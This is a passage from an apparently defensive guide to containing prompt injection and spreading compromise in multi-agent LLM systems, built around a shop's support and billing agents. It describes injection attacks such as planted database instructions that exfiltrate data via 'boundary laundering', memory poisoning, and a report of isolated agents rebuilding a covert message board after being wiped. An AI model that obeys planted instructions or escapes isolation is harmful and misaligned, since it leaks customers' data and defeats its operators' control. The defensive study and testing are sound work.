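Researchers at Google DeepMind identified this gap in 2025 and built CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", to close it. As Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains, the privileged model turns the request into a program in a restricted form of Python before anyone reads untrusted data. For the kettle refund, the program might look like this:

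```
ticket = read_ticket(8841)
number = ask_quarantined("Which order?", ticket, OrderNumber)
reason = ask_quarantined("Why a refund?", ticket, Reason)
order  = find_own_order(number, customer)
refund(order, reason)
```

A custom interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. For every variable, it records where the value came from and who may read it. CaMeL calls these records capabilities, although, unlike Hardy's capabilities, they are labels on data and don't grant access to anything. In this program, *ticket* comes from an untrusted source, so *number* and *reason* do too.

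Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function that checks the arguments and their labels and allows or denies the call. In the shop, the policy for *refund* would allow the call only if the order had passed the ownership check in *find_own_order*. In Willison's example, the policy for sending mail requires a trusted recipient, and the system can ask the user about an unknown address.

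Hostile text can therefore change a variable's value and affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a line to the program.

CaMeL assumes that the request is trustworthy. That suits a personal assistant better than a support desk, where the request comes from a stranger. If the shop gave the customer's ticket to the privileged model as its request, the attacker would control the program the model writes. The shop has to write its own request, such as "handle ticket 8841 under the refund rules", and treat the ticket as data.

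### FIDES

Costa and colleagues built FIDES at Microsoft. It keeps the usual agent loop, in which the model chooses one step, sees the result and chooses the next. The model's context has its own label. When part of a tool's result has a more restrictive label than the context, FIDES stores that part in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. For example, the model might see a ticket's date and order total but not the customer's message.

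The model then has three ways to use a hidden value:

- It can pass the variable to another tool without reading it.
- It can have an isolated model with no tools answer a question about the value, and the answer goes into a new variable.
- It can inspect a variable. The content then enters the context and lowers its label, which may rule out later actions.

FIDES adds an answer's type to the answer's label. A yes-or-no answer can carry less information than a choice from a list, which can carry less than free text. A policy can therefore allow a consequential action after the model has read an untrusted yes-or-no answer, but forbid it after the model has read an untrusted paragraph.

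Two general policies provide most of the protection. The first requires a consequential call to come from a trusted context and have trusted arguments. The second allows data to go only to recipients who are allowed to read it. The operator can relax the first policy for particular arguments. For example, the operator might require a message's recipient to come from a trusted source but let its text come from a web search.

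### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Both systems have been tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings. Attackers plant instructions in the data that the agent reads. Costa and colleagues ran FIDES with GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack. The "basic" agent puts every tool result straight into its context.

| Setting | Basic, no policies | Basic with policies | FIDES with policies |
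| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average of the four | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

Without policies, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic agent and 21 against FIDES, after the researchers removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged. With policies, none succeeded against either. The policies provide the firm protection, and hiding data in variables lets the agent complete some tasks that the policies would otherwise block.

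The paper's headline result, that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic planner, comes from comparing the last two columns. FIDES's completion rate is about 34 percentage points lower than an unprotected agent's. The stronger model o1 did better, reaching 68% in the travel setting. With policies turned off, the o1 version of FIDES was only 6.3% behind the basic agent.

Some of the failed tasks are ones the system is meant to refuse. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is what an attacker wants the agent to do. Other tasks failed because GPT-4o confused variable names or read things it didn't need.

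The zero also depends on how the fields were labeled. AgentDojo has no labels, so the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks targeted it. An operator doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will target and may leave a dangerous one marked as trusted. The tests also left out the restricted answer types, so they provide no evidence about exceptions like the shop's list of reasons.

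The figures for CaMeL vary more. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, report a 67% completion rate on AgentDojo. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, ran an adapted version of CaMeL. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw completed 59 and let 4 attacks through. The researchers had an interest in SecureClaw doing better, and the adaptation may have caused CaMeL to fail some tasks.

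Tool documentation can also make a large difference. CaMeL's privileged model has to write code that handles a tool's output without seeing that output, so it needs an exact description of the format. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that AgentDojo's default tool descriptions don't include one, and the researchers had to add it to get reasonable results.

Protection also makes an agent slower and more expensive to run. Tallam and Miller estimate that the second model roughly doubles the number of model calls, and that a task such as checking ten emails can take over ten seconds. The quarantined model can be smaller and cheaper than the planning model. FIDES needs extra turns for its isolated queries, and Costa and colleagues had not yet tried to make it efficient. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) describes the delay as a practical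 obstacle for agents that have to answer quickly.

### Work on these designs in 2026

CaMeL protects a single agent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that the protection can fail when one agent passes data to another. They connected an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, each running CaMeL, and asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. An attacker's instruction, planted in the database, was to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents correctly kept the text in variables. The orchestrator then inserted the summary into its message to the notification agent, which treats whatever the orchestrator sends as a trusted request. The notification agent wrote a program with an extra line that emailed the data to the attacker.

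The researchers call this boundary laundering. In Denning's terms, the system dropped a label between two steps, so the steps no longer formed a safe sequence. The researchers also prove that, under mild assumptions, any hierarchy of two or more such agents with an untrusted tool is vulnerable to this on at least one request. In the shop, running CaMeL in both agents would not be enough if the support agent could still write the billing agent's task in free text.

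Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message into an instruction and a set of variables. The interpreter ensures that the instruction doesn't depend on any tool's output. Everything else goes in the variables, with its labels, and the receiving agent's planner can't see their contents. The shop's instruction would always be "refund the order in the variable *order* for the reason in the variable *reason*".

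The researchers split AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attacked tasks with each of five models. Averaged over the models, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of runs without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0% with multi-CaMeL. The rate without CaMeL varied widely between models. It was 36.1% for GPT-4.1 and 0% for GPT-5.5, so this benchmark couldn't show any security benefit for GPT-5.5.

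On a separate benchmark of professional tasks, running CaMeL in each agent lowered completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. With the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. All these tests ran without data policies, so the results show that hostile text couldn't change the agents' plans, but not whether it could put a wrong value into a correct plan.

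Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, check CaMeL's program before it runs. Their tool converts the program into a set of states and uses a model checker, the kind of program that generated the early attack graphs, to look for a path that breaks a rule. One of their rules would suit the shop well:

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "in every state on every path", and "tainted" means the value depends on untrusted data. If the checker finds a violation, the privileged model gets a description of it and can try to repair the plan before any tool is called. Rules can also require something to happen eventually, such as closing every open ticket, which CaMeL's call-by-call policies can't naturally express. The checker simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

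Other work extends the idea to agents and attacks that the original designs did not cover. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner writes all its steps and branches in advance, and only a quarantined model sees the screenshots. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) uses isolated planning to defend against hostile tool descriptions, which FIDES assumes are trustworthy. Its method used about 1.45 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent on AgentDojo.

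All these figures come from benchmarks, not from systems with real customers. In July 2025, Tallam and Miller still described CaMeL as a prototype that needed work before companies could rely on it. The labelling and typed messages in the shop are simple enough to build without CaMeL.

### The Rule of Two

A team that can't build an interpreter can restrict what each agent is able to do. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties:

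- A: the agent processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent should have at most two of the three within one session (one context window). If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check has to approve the agent's actions.

The shop's support agent has all three, since it reads tickets and web pages, can see customer data and sends email. The shop could weaken C by letting the agent email only the customer who opened the ticket. An attacker could still become an approved recipient by opening a ticket, so the shop must also prevent the agent from reading anyone else's tickets.

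The billing agent has A as well as B and C, because a ticket's text can reach it through the support agent or through a note from an earlier session. Applying the rule to each agent separately would miss A, much as using CaMeL in each agent missed boundary laundering. If an agent receives anything from a component that reads untrustworthy input, the shop has to count that as untrustworthy input too, unless a typed message or a reliable label stands between the two.

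If a person had to approve every refund, 60 refunds an hour would mean one approval a minute, and Meta itself warns about users who approve actions without checking them. Human approval works better for the few refunds above a set amount.

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) describes a 2025 paper by researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and other organisations. The researchers state that their patterns deliberately give up agents' ability to solve arbitrary tasks in exchange for security.

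| Design | What hostile text can still do | What the operator gives up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dual-model pattern | Supply a false value, such as an email address | A planner that can read what it works on, and simple code |
| CaMeL | Supply values that the policies permit, and steer between planned branches | Plans that change after reading untrusted text, and time to maintain policies |
| FIDES | The same, and influence later steps through short answers that the model inspects | Many tasks that depend on reading before acting, and speed |
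| Rule of Two | Anything the agent's two remaining properties allow, such as giving a wrong answer | Unattended work that needs all three properties |

For the shop, the typed message to the billing agent is the best place to start. It needs little code and protects the one service that pays out money. CaMeL or FIDES would be more useful for the support agent, whose work varies too much for a fixed format.

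### Why filters don't set a limit

Many teams instead put a filter in front of the agent, or ask a second model to judge whether a text or an action looks hostile. This takes less work, blocks fewer legitimate tasks, and stops many attacks, but nobody can predict which attacks it will miss.

Willison considers 99% detection a failing grade in security, because attackers look for the remaining 1%. As in the earlier page filter example, an attacker can keep trying, and an attacker who can test wordings on a copy of the filter may need only one ticket. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that large-scale red teaming in which attackers adapt to the defence has found successful attacks against every frontier model tested.

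A second model doesn't change this, because it has to read the attacker's text or the first model's account of it, and the same wording may fool both models. A second model helps most when it has access to something the attacker can't influence, such as the order record.

Measured attack success rates also depend on the test. *AgentDyn* (2026) compared defences on AgentDojo and on a new set of more dynamic tasks. Attacks on Meta SecAlign, a model trained to separate instructions from data, succeeded in 1.9% of cases on AgentDojo and 9.0% on the new set. The share of tasks the model completed under attack fell from about 80% on AgentDojo to 53.4% on the new set.

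The shop still benefits from a filter, because fewer hostile tickets reach the agents and the filter's alerts may reveal a campaign. But the filter shouldn't be allowed to change a ticket's label from "untrusted" to "trusted". Costa and colleagues mention upgrading a document's label after a classifier has checked it, and warn that this can dilute the guarantee. An attacker would then only need to fool the classifier to have hostile text treated as trusted.

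### When labels spread too far

A label that can only become more restrictive tends to spread. Suppose 5% of the items that the shop's agents read are untrusted, and each memory note summarises 20 items. The chance that a note contains at least one untrusted item is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A weekly digest of three such notes has a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of being untrusted. After a few weeks, almost everything in the memory store is untrusted and the agents can't act on it. The basic agent with policies had this problem in AgentDojo's Slack setting, where it completed 20% of tasks instead of 93.3%.

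Finer labels help. The host can label a ticket's date and order number separately from its text, and the memory store can keep notes from different sources apart. Some researchers try to work out which inputs influenced a model's answer and combine only the labels of those inputs. This permits more actions, but it is hard to trace an answer precisely, and a wrong trace removes a label that should have stayed.

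When a rule stops work, the most common remedy is probably to add an exception. Each exception needs an owner and a record of what it lets through. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, is nervous about any design that requires ordinary users to write or approve such rules.

### False values and wrong labels

A value can have the right type and still be false. Like narrow tokens, labels limit the harm a lie about a working kettle can do, but they can't detect the lie. Even a single yes-or-no answer can matter a great deal when the question is, for example, whether an account holder is authorised. Such an answer has to come from the shop's own records. Several small answers can also carry more information together, since ten yes-or-no answers allow 1,024 combinations.

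Information can leak without any data moving. Denning's example is the statement "if a = 0 then b := 0". If b started out different from 0, anyone who looks at b afterwards learns whether a was 0, even when the assignment didn't run. Similarly, if the support agent emails a manufacturer only when a ticket mentions an injury, the email's arrival reveals the injury, even if its text is a standard template. FIDES doesn't block such leaks, because a rule strict enough to stop them would forbid nearly every outside call after the agent had read anything confidential. Tallam and Miller point out similar leaks in CaMeL through the number of times a loop runs, error messages and timing.

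The scheme also depends on the programs that attach and check the labels. If the ticket server labelled its own tickets, an attacker who controlled it could mark a hostile ticket as trusted, and every later check would pass. The host should therefore assign labels according to which server the data came from and ignore any label the server supplies. A malicious package in the host or the interpreter could still remove every label.

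CaMeLoT treats a value that the planner writes directly into the program as trusted. An attacker who controls the model gateway could therefore get their own card number treated as trusted by replacing the planner's reply with a program that contains it. In the shop, the attack would still fail if the payments service accepts only an order number and looks up the card itself.

Labels are also easy to lose when data leaves the organisation that attached them. Multi-CaMeL preserves labels on data passed between two agents only if both run its interpreter. An outside vendor's agent may accept a labelled document and return unlabelled text. A member of staff may also copy an untrusted note into a document that the shop's agents trust. Even inside one company, the original label may be a guess. Costa and colleagues used an email's sender and recipients to infer who may read it, although someone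 may have forwarded it more widely.

The shop can treat everything that arrives from outside as untrusted, including data it sent out and got back. This loses some useful information, such as a manufacturer's genuine recall notice. To act on the notice automatically, the shop could fetch the recall list from the manufacturer over an authenticated connection and have a fixed program compare the model numbers. It would then rely on the manufacturer's systems as well as its own.

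## Detecting, stopping and recovering from a spreading compromise

Labels and typed messages limit what hostile text can do, but they don't stop a stolen token or a malicious package, and any exception may let something through. When a compromise does occur, the shop has to find everything it touched, stop it from spreading and repair the damage. To find what it touched, the shop needs records it was already keeping when the attack began.

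### A record of what led to what

Suppose the shop discovers on Friday that Wednesday's recall page was hostile. To trace the page's effects, an investigator needs to know what each component used when it acted. Each event therefore needs an identifier and a list of the earlier events it drew on.

| Event | Day | Component | What happened | Drew on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Wednesday | Web reader | Returned the recall page | None |
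| 2 | Wednesday | Ticket server | Returned the customer's ticket | None |
| 3 | Wednesday | Support agent | Sent a refund task for order 512 | 1, 2 |
| 4 | Wednesday | Support agent | Saved the note "kettle under recall" | 1, 2 |
| 5 | Wednesday | Authorization server | Issued a token to the billing agent | 3 |
| 6 | Wednesday | Payments service | Paid $40 on order 512 | 3, 5 |
| 7 | Thursday | Billing agent | Approved a refund on order 730, another kettle | 4 |
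| 8 | Thursday | Payments service | Paid $35 on order 730 | 7 |

An investigator who starts at event 1 and follows the links in the last column forwards will reach events 3 to 8. They can also start from the odd refund in event 8 and follow the links back to the page. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory in agents, recommends recording such a link for every action, so that anyone who finds one bad record has a limited list of decisions to repair. A link shows only that one event could have influenced another. To confirm that the page caused the refund, the shop would have to replay the run or use the removal test from Yang and colleagues.

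A spreading compromise can look harmless when each service's log is read separately. The web reader's log shows a successful fetch, the memory store's shows a write with a valid key, the authorization server's shows a token for a genuine component, and the payments service's shows a refund within the limit. Yang and colleagues find this pattern in control-flow hijacking, an attack that reaches a privileged tool through trusted agents. Each step can pass its own check, and the violation becomes clear only when someone traces the origin and authority of the steps across the whole run. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) adds that agents can chain actions across services to gain privileges that nobody explicitly granted.

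Many microservice teams already give each request an identifier and pass it along with every call. This identifier would connect events 1 to 6 but miss events 7 and 8, because Thursday's refund began as a new request and its only connection to the page is the note.

A compromised component can write false log entries, so the receiving service should record each event too. The log should contain a token's identifier instead of the token itself, so that it can't leak credentials the way LiteLLM's logs did. Anything in a model's context can affect its output, so the last column has to list everything in that context. A forward trace therefore lists everything the compromise may have affected, including some things it didn't.

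### INFA-Guard

A trace shows where hostile text could have gone, but not which agents it persuaded. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tries to identify those agents from the messages agents send. It distinguishes attack agents, which the attacker controls directly, from infected agents, which gave a correct answer at first and a wrong one after receiving other agents' messages. Earlier defences mostly sorted agents into attackers and benign ones.

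The system watches a group of agents that discuss a question over several rounds. After each round it does the following:

1. It converts each agent's replies into numbers that represent their meaning, and computes the latest reply, the change since the previous one and the average so far.
2. It feeds these, along with the messages between agents, into a graph neural network, a model that combines data about each agent with data about its neighbours. The output is two probabilities per agent, one for being an attack agent and one for being infected.
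3. It checks the result against the network. An agent can only pick up the error from a neighbour, so an infected agent with no suspicious neighbour is either a false alarm or a sign of an attacker that the model missed.
4. It replaces attack agents with a copy of the agent that looks least like an attacker, and has a language model rewrite the infected agents' replies.

The researchers measured attack success as the share of agents with malicious or wrong output. With GPT-4o-mini and randomly connected agents, INFA-Guard lowered this share after three rounds from 67.5% to 2.1% for tool attacks and from 38.3% to 6.1% for memory attacks. It increased input tokens by 7.2% and output tokens by 9.3%. The paper claims the lowest attack success in every scenario, but in its own results with Qwen3-235B, the older defence AgentSafe held tool attacks to 0.3%, compared with 3.7% for INFA-Guard.

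INFA-Guard can't act until it has seen at least one round of discussion, and its training needs labelled examples of attacks.

### Affected agents left in place

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether defending against the attack agents alone is enough. They let attack agents start the spread, then compared no defence, a defence against attack agents only, and a defence against both attack and infected agents. They report that attack success in round 3 was 11% higher for memory attacks and 30% higher for tool attacks when the infected agents stayed in place.

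The 11% and 30% figures compare two defences at the same moment, not growth in attack success after the source was gone. The paper reports that attack success grew between rounds 1 and 3 by 7% for memory attacks and 5% for tool attacks, apparently with only the attack agents handled. It doesn't specify whether these are percentage points or relative increases, but points are more likely because the 33% average reduction in its abstract matches its results only in points.

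The sizes are doubtful for another reason. In the paper's detailed results, attack success with no defence rose between rounds 1 and 3 from 27.3% to 38.3% for memory attacks and from 37.5% to 67.5% for tool attacks. Those increases are exactly 11 and 30 points. This may be a coincidence, or the paper's text may describe the wrong comparison.

A rougher check compares INFA-Guard with G-Safeguard, an earlier defence that looks only for attack agents and cuts their links. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, attack success after three rounds was higher with G-Safeguard, by 12 points for memory attacks and 11 points for tool attacks. Another group repeated the comparison and found gaps of 6 and 8 points. The two defences differ in other ways, so the gaps may have other causes, but they support the same conclusion. The shop has good reason to deal with every agent that read a compromised agent's output,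 but much less reason to rely on the 30% figure.

*Airlock* (2026) describes a runtime for agents that take external actions. The runtime records what each agent read. If an agent's output turns out to be bad, the runtime stops only the actions that the bad data reached, so unrelated work can continue.

### PropGuard

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who repeated the comparison, try in *PropGuard* to reconstruct an attack's path as well as list the affected agents. Their graph has a separate point for each agent in each round. A quick scoring model reads only the agents' replies and picks the three most suspicious points. A small language model trained for the task then explores outwards from each one. At each step, it receives the messages, memory contents and tool results near the points it has chosen so far, and either adds a neighbouring point or stops.

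A larger model then judges which of the collected points are harmful, and whether the harm came from a message, a tool, memory or the agent itself. PropGuard treats harmful points with no harmful predecessor as sources. It repairs them, for example by cleaning a memory entry, and reruns everything downstream in the original order.

Repairing suspicious agents preserved more useful work than removing them. When they were removed instead of repaired, the share of tasks in which the group as a whole resisted the attack fell from 96.7% to 86.7% for tool attacks and from 93.3% to 85.0% for memory attacks.

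The table shows the attack success each paper reports for randomly connected GPT-4o-mini agents over three rounds. "Misleading prompts" refers to a set of common-sense questions.

| Attack | Zhou: no defence | Zhou: INFA-Guard | Yan: no defence | Yan: INFA-Guard | Yan: PropGuard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misleading prompts | 59.3% | 23.3% | 44.7% | 28.7% | 18.3% |
| Tool attack | 67.5% | 2.1% | 48.3% | 17.7% | 7.3% |
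| Memory attack | 38.3% | 6.1% | 45.7% | 12.3% | 7.7% |

INFA-Guard did clearly worse when the second group tested it. The undefended rates also differ, even though Yan and colleagues followed the earlier paper's protocol, so something in the conditions must have changed. Each group's system did best in that group's own tests, and no third group's results show which is better.

PropGuard can also flag the wrong agent. In one memory attack, the scoring model ranked honest agents above the real attackers, so all three starting points for the exploration were wrong. The exploration still found every attacker, but it also flagged one honest agent. The only consequence was that this agent had to rewrite its answer.

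Mistakes would do more harm in the shop. Both papers study groups that discuss a question, where a majority of honest agents can pull the others back to the right answer. The shop has only two agents, which do different jobs, so there is no majority to correct a mistake. PropGuard's main results also come from repairs made after all three rounds had finished. It can rerun a discussion, but it can't reverse a refund that the payments service has already paid. Neither system would detect a thief who uses a stolen token without sending any agent a message.

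### Circuit breakers and bulkheads

Detection takes time, so the shop also needs limits that work before anyone has recognised an attack. Engineers already use two such devices against ordinary faults. A circuit breaker is a small program that sits between a caller and a service and counts failed calls. After, say, five failures in a row it opens, meaning it refuses further calls immediately so that callers don't have to wait for a service that is down. After a pause it lets one trial call through, and closes again if the call succeeds. A bulkhead, named after the walls that divide a ship's hull, limits each caller to its own share of a resource, such as ten connections, so that one stuck caller can't use up the whole resource.

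An ordinary circuit breaker opens on errors, so it doesn't stop false refunds, which are successful calls. To help, it has to count sensitive actions or refusals instead.

Suppose the payments service allows at most 20 refunds an hour, of at most $50 each. An attacker with full control of the billing agent can then take no more than $1,000 an hour. The limit has to apply to any 60-minute period. If the count resets on the hour, the attacker can take $1,000 at 10:59 and another $1,000 at 11:00.

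The service must also update the count before it pays. *Bounded Agents* (2026), which gives each agent a budget for the damage it can do, requires an update in one indivisible step before every action. Otherwise, two copies of the billing agent could both read a count of 19 and both go ahead. The scheme also prevents an agent from having a larger remaining budget than the agent that delegated to it. A single count at the payments service is simpler for the shop, since helper agents then add nothing to the total.

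A limit also has to allow honest customers their refunds. The shop in the earlier example handles 60 refunds an hour, so a limit of 20 would turn away two customers in three. A limit of 80 would rarely affect honest customers, but it raises the possible loss to $4,000 an hour. An attacker who knows the limit is 20 can take nineteen $50 refunds every hour, or $159,600 a week, so the shop also needs a daily limit and someone who compares the totals with a normal week.

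Refusals can reveal an attacker before any money leaves, because an attacker who doesn't know which orders qualify for a refund may try many of them. If the billing agent normally gets one refusal a day and then gets ten in five minutes, the breaker should open. It should stay open until a person closes it. The payments service is working normally, so the usual trial call would succeed and close the breaker too soon.

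Bulkheads need a similar change, because separate connections contain a fault, but an attacker can still cross if both sides share a memory store or an administrator key. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes nested layers of sandbox, file restrictions, network restrictions, rate limits and spending caps, intended partly to guard against actions that are safe individually but dangerous together. It is hard to find the tightest set of layers that still lets the agent finish its work.

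### The order of response

Once the shop has good reason to think the billing agent is compromised, the order of the next steps matters, because an attacker can undo a step taken too early.

1. **Stop privileged actions and shared writes.** The payments service and the email server refuse requests from both agents, and the memory store refuses new notes. This comes first because money and emails are the hardest things to get back. The receiving services have to enforce it, since a compromised agent may ignore an instruction to stop.
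2. **Remove the ability to obtain new tokens.** The authorization server refuses further exchanges, and an administrator withdraws the agent's cloud permissions. If the shop replaced passwords first, malware that requests its own tokens, as the Microsoft package tried to do, could simply get more.
3. **Isolate.** The shop disconnects the agent's machine but keeps its memory and disk as evidence. It also disconnects agents that read the billing agent's output, until someone has checked them.
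4. **Revoke and rotate.** The shop cancels issued tokens and replaces stored keys, starting with any key that can create others. New keys go only to clean components, because an attacker who is still inside would read them. Someone then tries each old credential to make sure it fails, which would have caught Aqua's incomplete rotation.
5. **Rebuild.** The shop installs each affected component again from a clean base, with pinned versions.
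6. **Clean memory.** This follows the rebuild because a compromised agent would write the bad notes back.
7. **Restore in stages.** The agents first get read access only, then small refunds that a person approves, then normal limits.

Part of this order matches the advice that the security company StepSecurity gave after the Microsoft attack. Help Net Security reports that StepSecurity told users to isolate affected machines before running Python again, since starting Python would run the malicious code, and then to rebuild from a clean base. It also advised teams to review which programs and roles can obtain identity tokens. The rest of the order is based on reasoning about what an attacker could do between steps, not on a comparison of real recoveries.

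The one clear exception is when a thief is already using a stolen key from another machine. The shop should then revoke the key immediately, because isolating the billing agent has no effect on the thief's copy of the key. In a large group of agents, operators should isolate compromised agents without waiting for a full investigation, since reducing the time they are in contact with others can bring the spread below the growth threshold.

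### Cleaning memory

Suppose the compromised agent wrote 40 notes, and 15 other notes drew on them, such as a weekly summary and the billing agent's own notes about kettles. Deleting only the 40 would leave 15 of the 55 bad entries active. Following the links in the event record would find these 15, including those that another agent wrote, which a search by author would miss.

The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) measures a rollback against all the discovered descendants of a bad entry, not just the entry someone first reported. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly warns that contamination can return from summaries, search indexes and copies after a cleanup that seemed successful.

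Many memory systems keep a history by marking outdated entries as invalid instead of deleting them. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested whether the mark has any effect. In most of their nine scenarios, they stored an old policy that allowed a harmful action, such as sending personal data to outside vendors, and a newer policy that forbade it. They then asked an ordinary question and let agents running on nine models act on the answer.

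Two of the systems returned the policy marked as superseded every time and ranked it above its replacement. Agents then took the harmful action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. Telling the model to disregard superseded facts lowered the rate only to 37.2%, because the text it received didn't show which policy was old. Filtering out marked entries at the store lowered the rate to zero. One of the two systems, mem0, has such a filter on by default, but the researchers had switched it off.

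The old policies in this experiment were the organisation's own, and no attacker was involved. But a memory store that returns entries regardless of how they are marked would probably return a quarantined hostile note too. After a cleanup, the shop should run ordinary queries on the memory store to check that the hostile notes no longer come back.

Deleting a hostile memory works well if the operator knows which entry to delete. In *MemPoison* (2026), removing the known hostile entry and searching the memory store again restored clean behaviour in over 90% of the cases analysed. *MemSecBench* (2026) used a stricter test, which required a repair to remove the hostile memory and keep the good ones. Only 56.1% of repairs passed, and more failed because they lost good memories than because they left hostile ones.

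*memorywire* (2026) compared seven recovery procedures on a store with 30 hostile entries. The score combines the share of bad entries removed, the share of useful content kept and the resistance to the bad entries returning. Wiping the whole store and doing nothing both score zero. The best procedure deleted everything from untrusted sources and scored 0.64 out of 1. It used the source field that memorywire itself provides, so the result is also advertising for the product. No automatic procedure could remove an instruction inside an otherwise true note from a trusted source without destroying the note. memorywire sets such notes aside for a person to review.

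Sometimes the shop will see harm without knowing which stored note caused it. *MemAudit* (2026) ranks the possible causes by combining an estimate of each note's effect on the harmful behaviour with a search for notes that don't fit with the rest. Removing the notes it identified substantially reduced attack success in two test settings.

Restoring a backup from before the attack avoids the search, but loses every legitimate note written since then. It can also bring back old permissions. If the backup includes the billing agent's configuration from before the shop introduced narrow tokens, restoring it may bring back the old standing token. *Always-On Agents* therefore treats a rollback as a change that must pass its own permission checks. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey had any way to roll back, and none reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it took.

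### Wrong quarantines, lost service and permanent harm

Most alarms will be false if attacks are rare. Suppose the shop has 1,000 conversations a day, two of them hostile, and a detector that catches 95% of hostile conversations and wrongly flags 2% of the others. The detector raises about 22 alarms a day, and 20 of them are false. If each alarm shut down the support agent for an hour, the agent would hardly ever be running.

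The response to a weak alarm should therefore be small and easy to reverse, such as holding one conversation's refund until somebody looks at it. *Airlock* has separate switches for holding and revoking, so the shop can keep revocation for stronger evidence, such as a refund that nobody requested.

An attacker who knows what triggers a quarantine can trigger one on purpose. *From Shield to Target* (2026) describes attacks that slow down safety checks with text that makes the checking model reason for far longer than usual. If one service checks every message between agents, the delay can spread through the whole workflow. The shop should decide in advance what happens when a check times out. For example, it can hold refunds but can probably send answers about delivery dates without the check.

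Stopping refunds makes customers wait, even when it is the right decision. At 60 requests an hour, a three-hour stop delays refunds for 180 customers. The payments service should queue their requests instead of rejecting them, and staff can pay the urgent ones by hand from an account that the agents can't use.

The payment processor may be able to recall a false refund, but the shop can't take back an email or a stranger's copy of a customer's address. Delaying refunds and some emails gives the shop time to notice an attack before they go out. If it usually notices an attack within 40 minutes and holds every refund for an hour, it can cancel most of the false ones, although honest customers also wait the extra hour. It could also hold emails to new recipients and send routine replies at once. For anything that has already gone out, the shop can at least use the event record to list the customers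 it has to tell.

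## Testing whether containment works

The shop now has typed messages, narrow tokens, refund limits and a planned order of response. The case for these safeguards rests mostly on reasoning about what an attacker could do, and that reasoning fails if an old token still works or a developer added a free-text field last month. The shop can test the safeguards by assuming that one component is already hostile and measuring how far the effects spread.

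Such a test does not examine how the attacker got in. If a tester starts with a hostile web page and the model happens to ignore it, the attack never reaches the controls behind the model, so the tester learns nothing about them.

### The hostile-component test

Engineers already test ordinary systems by fault injection. As *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains, they deliberately introduce faults at chosen interfaces and observe the effects downstream, because many faults are too rare or too dangerous to wait for on a live system. Here the fault is a component that behaves as an attacker would want:

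1. Build an isolated copy of the system with the same software, prompts and permissions, but with invented customers, a dummy payment processor and credentials that work nowhere else.
2. Run ordinary tasks through the copy and record the results.
3. Replace one component with a substitute that the tester controls. It keeps the original's address and credentials and misbehaves in ways the tester has chosen in advance.
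4. Run the same tasks again. At every other component, record what arrived, what the component decided and what it did.
5. Remove one connection and repeat step 4, to see whether the harm depended on it.
6. Reset the copy and go on to the next component.

The isolation in step 1 needs its own test. *Airlock* reports that the supposedly isolated OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face built their message board out of a shared package repository, which they had legitimate credentials to use. Halting the experiments and wiping the repository didn't end this, because newly started agents built another board within two days. The shop's copy therefore needs its own package mirror, and the tester should first confirm from inside the copy that the live services can't be reached.

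A compromised agent can send arbitrary messages, refuse tasks and delay them, according to *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026). A substitute for the support agent should do all of these and also try each of the agent's tokens at every service, since a thief wouldn't keep to the agent's usual calls. The messages can be harmless, because a request to refund a marked test order reveals an open path as well as a real attack would. The shop can replace the web reader without the vendor's code, because the substitute only has to answer requests in the same format.

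For step 4, *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes a suitable arrangement in which small programs sit between each agent and its tools, its model and the other agents. These programs introduce the faults and keep a separate record of them, so a tester can tell a fault that had no effect from one that never happened.

Li, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *MESA*, vary step 5: besides testing the system with a channel between agents removed, they also test it with the channel open but its messages replaced by filler that carries no information. Comparing the two results separates the effect of having the channel from the effect of what it carries. For the shop, a useful third test would allow only a typed order number through the channel to the billing agent, so that legitimate refunds continue. Li and colleagues also count an attack as successful only if the system gets the same task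 right without the attack, which is why the shop needs the ordinary runs in step 2.

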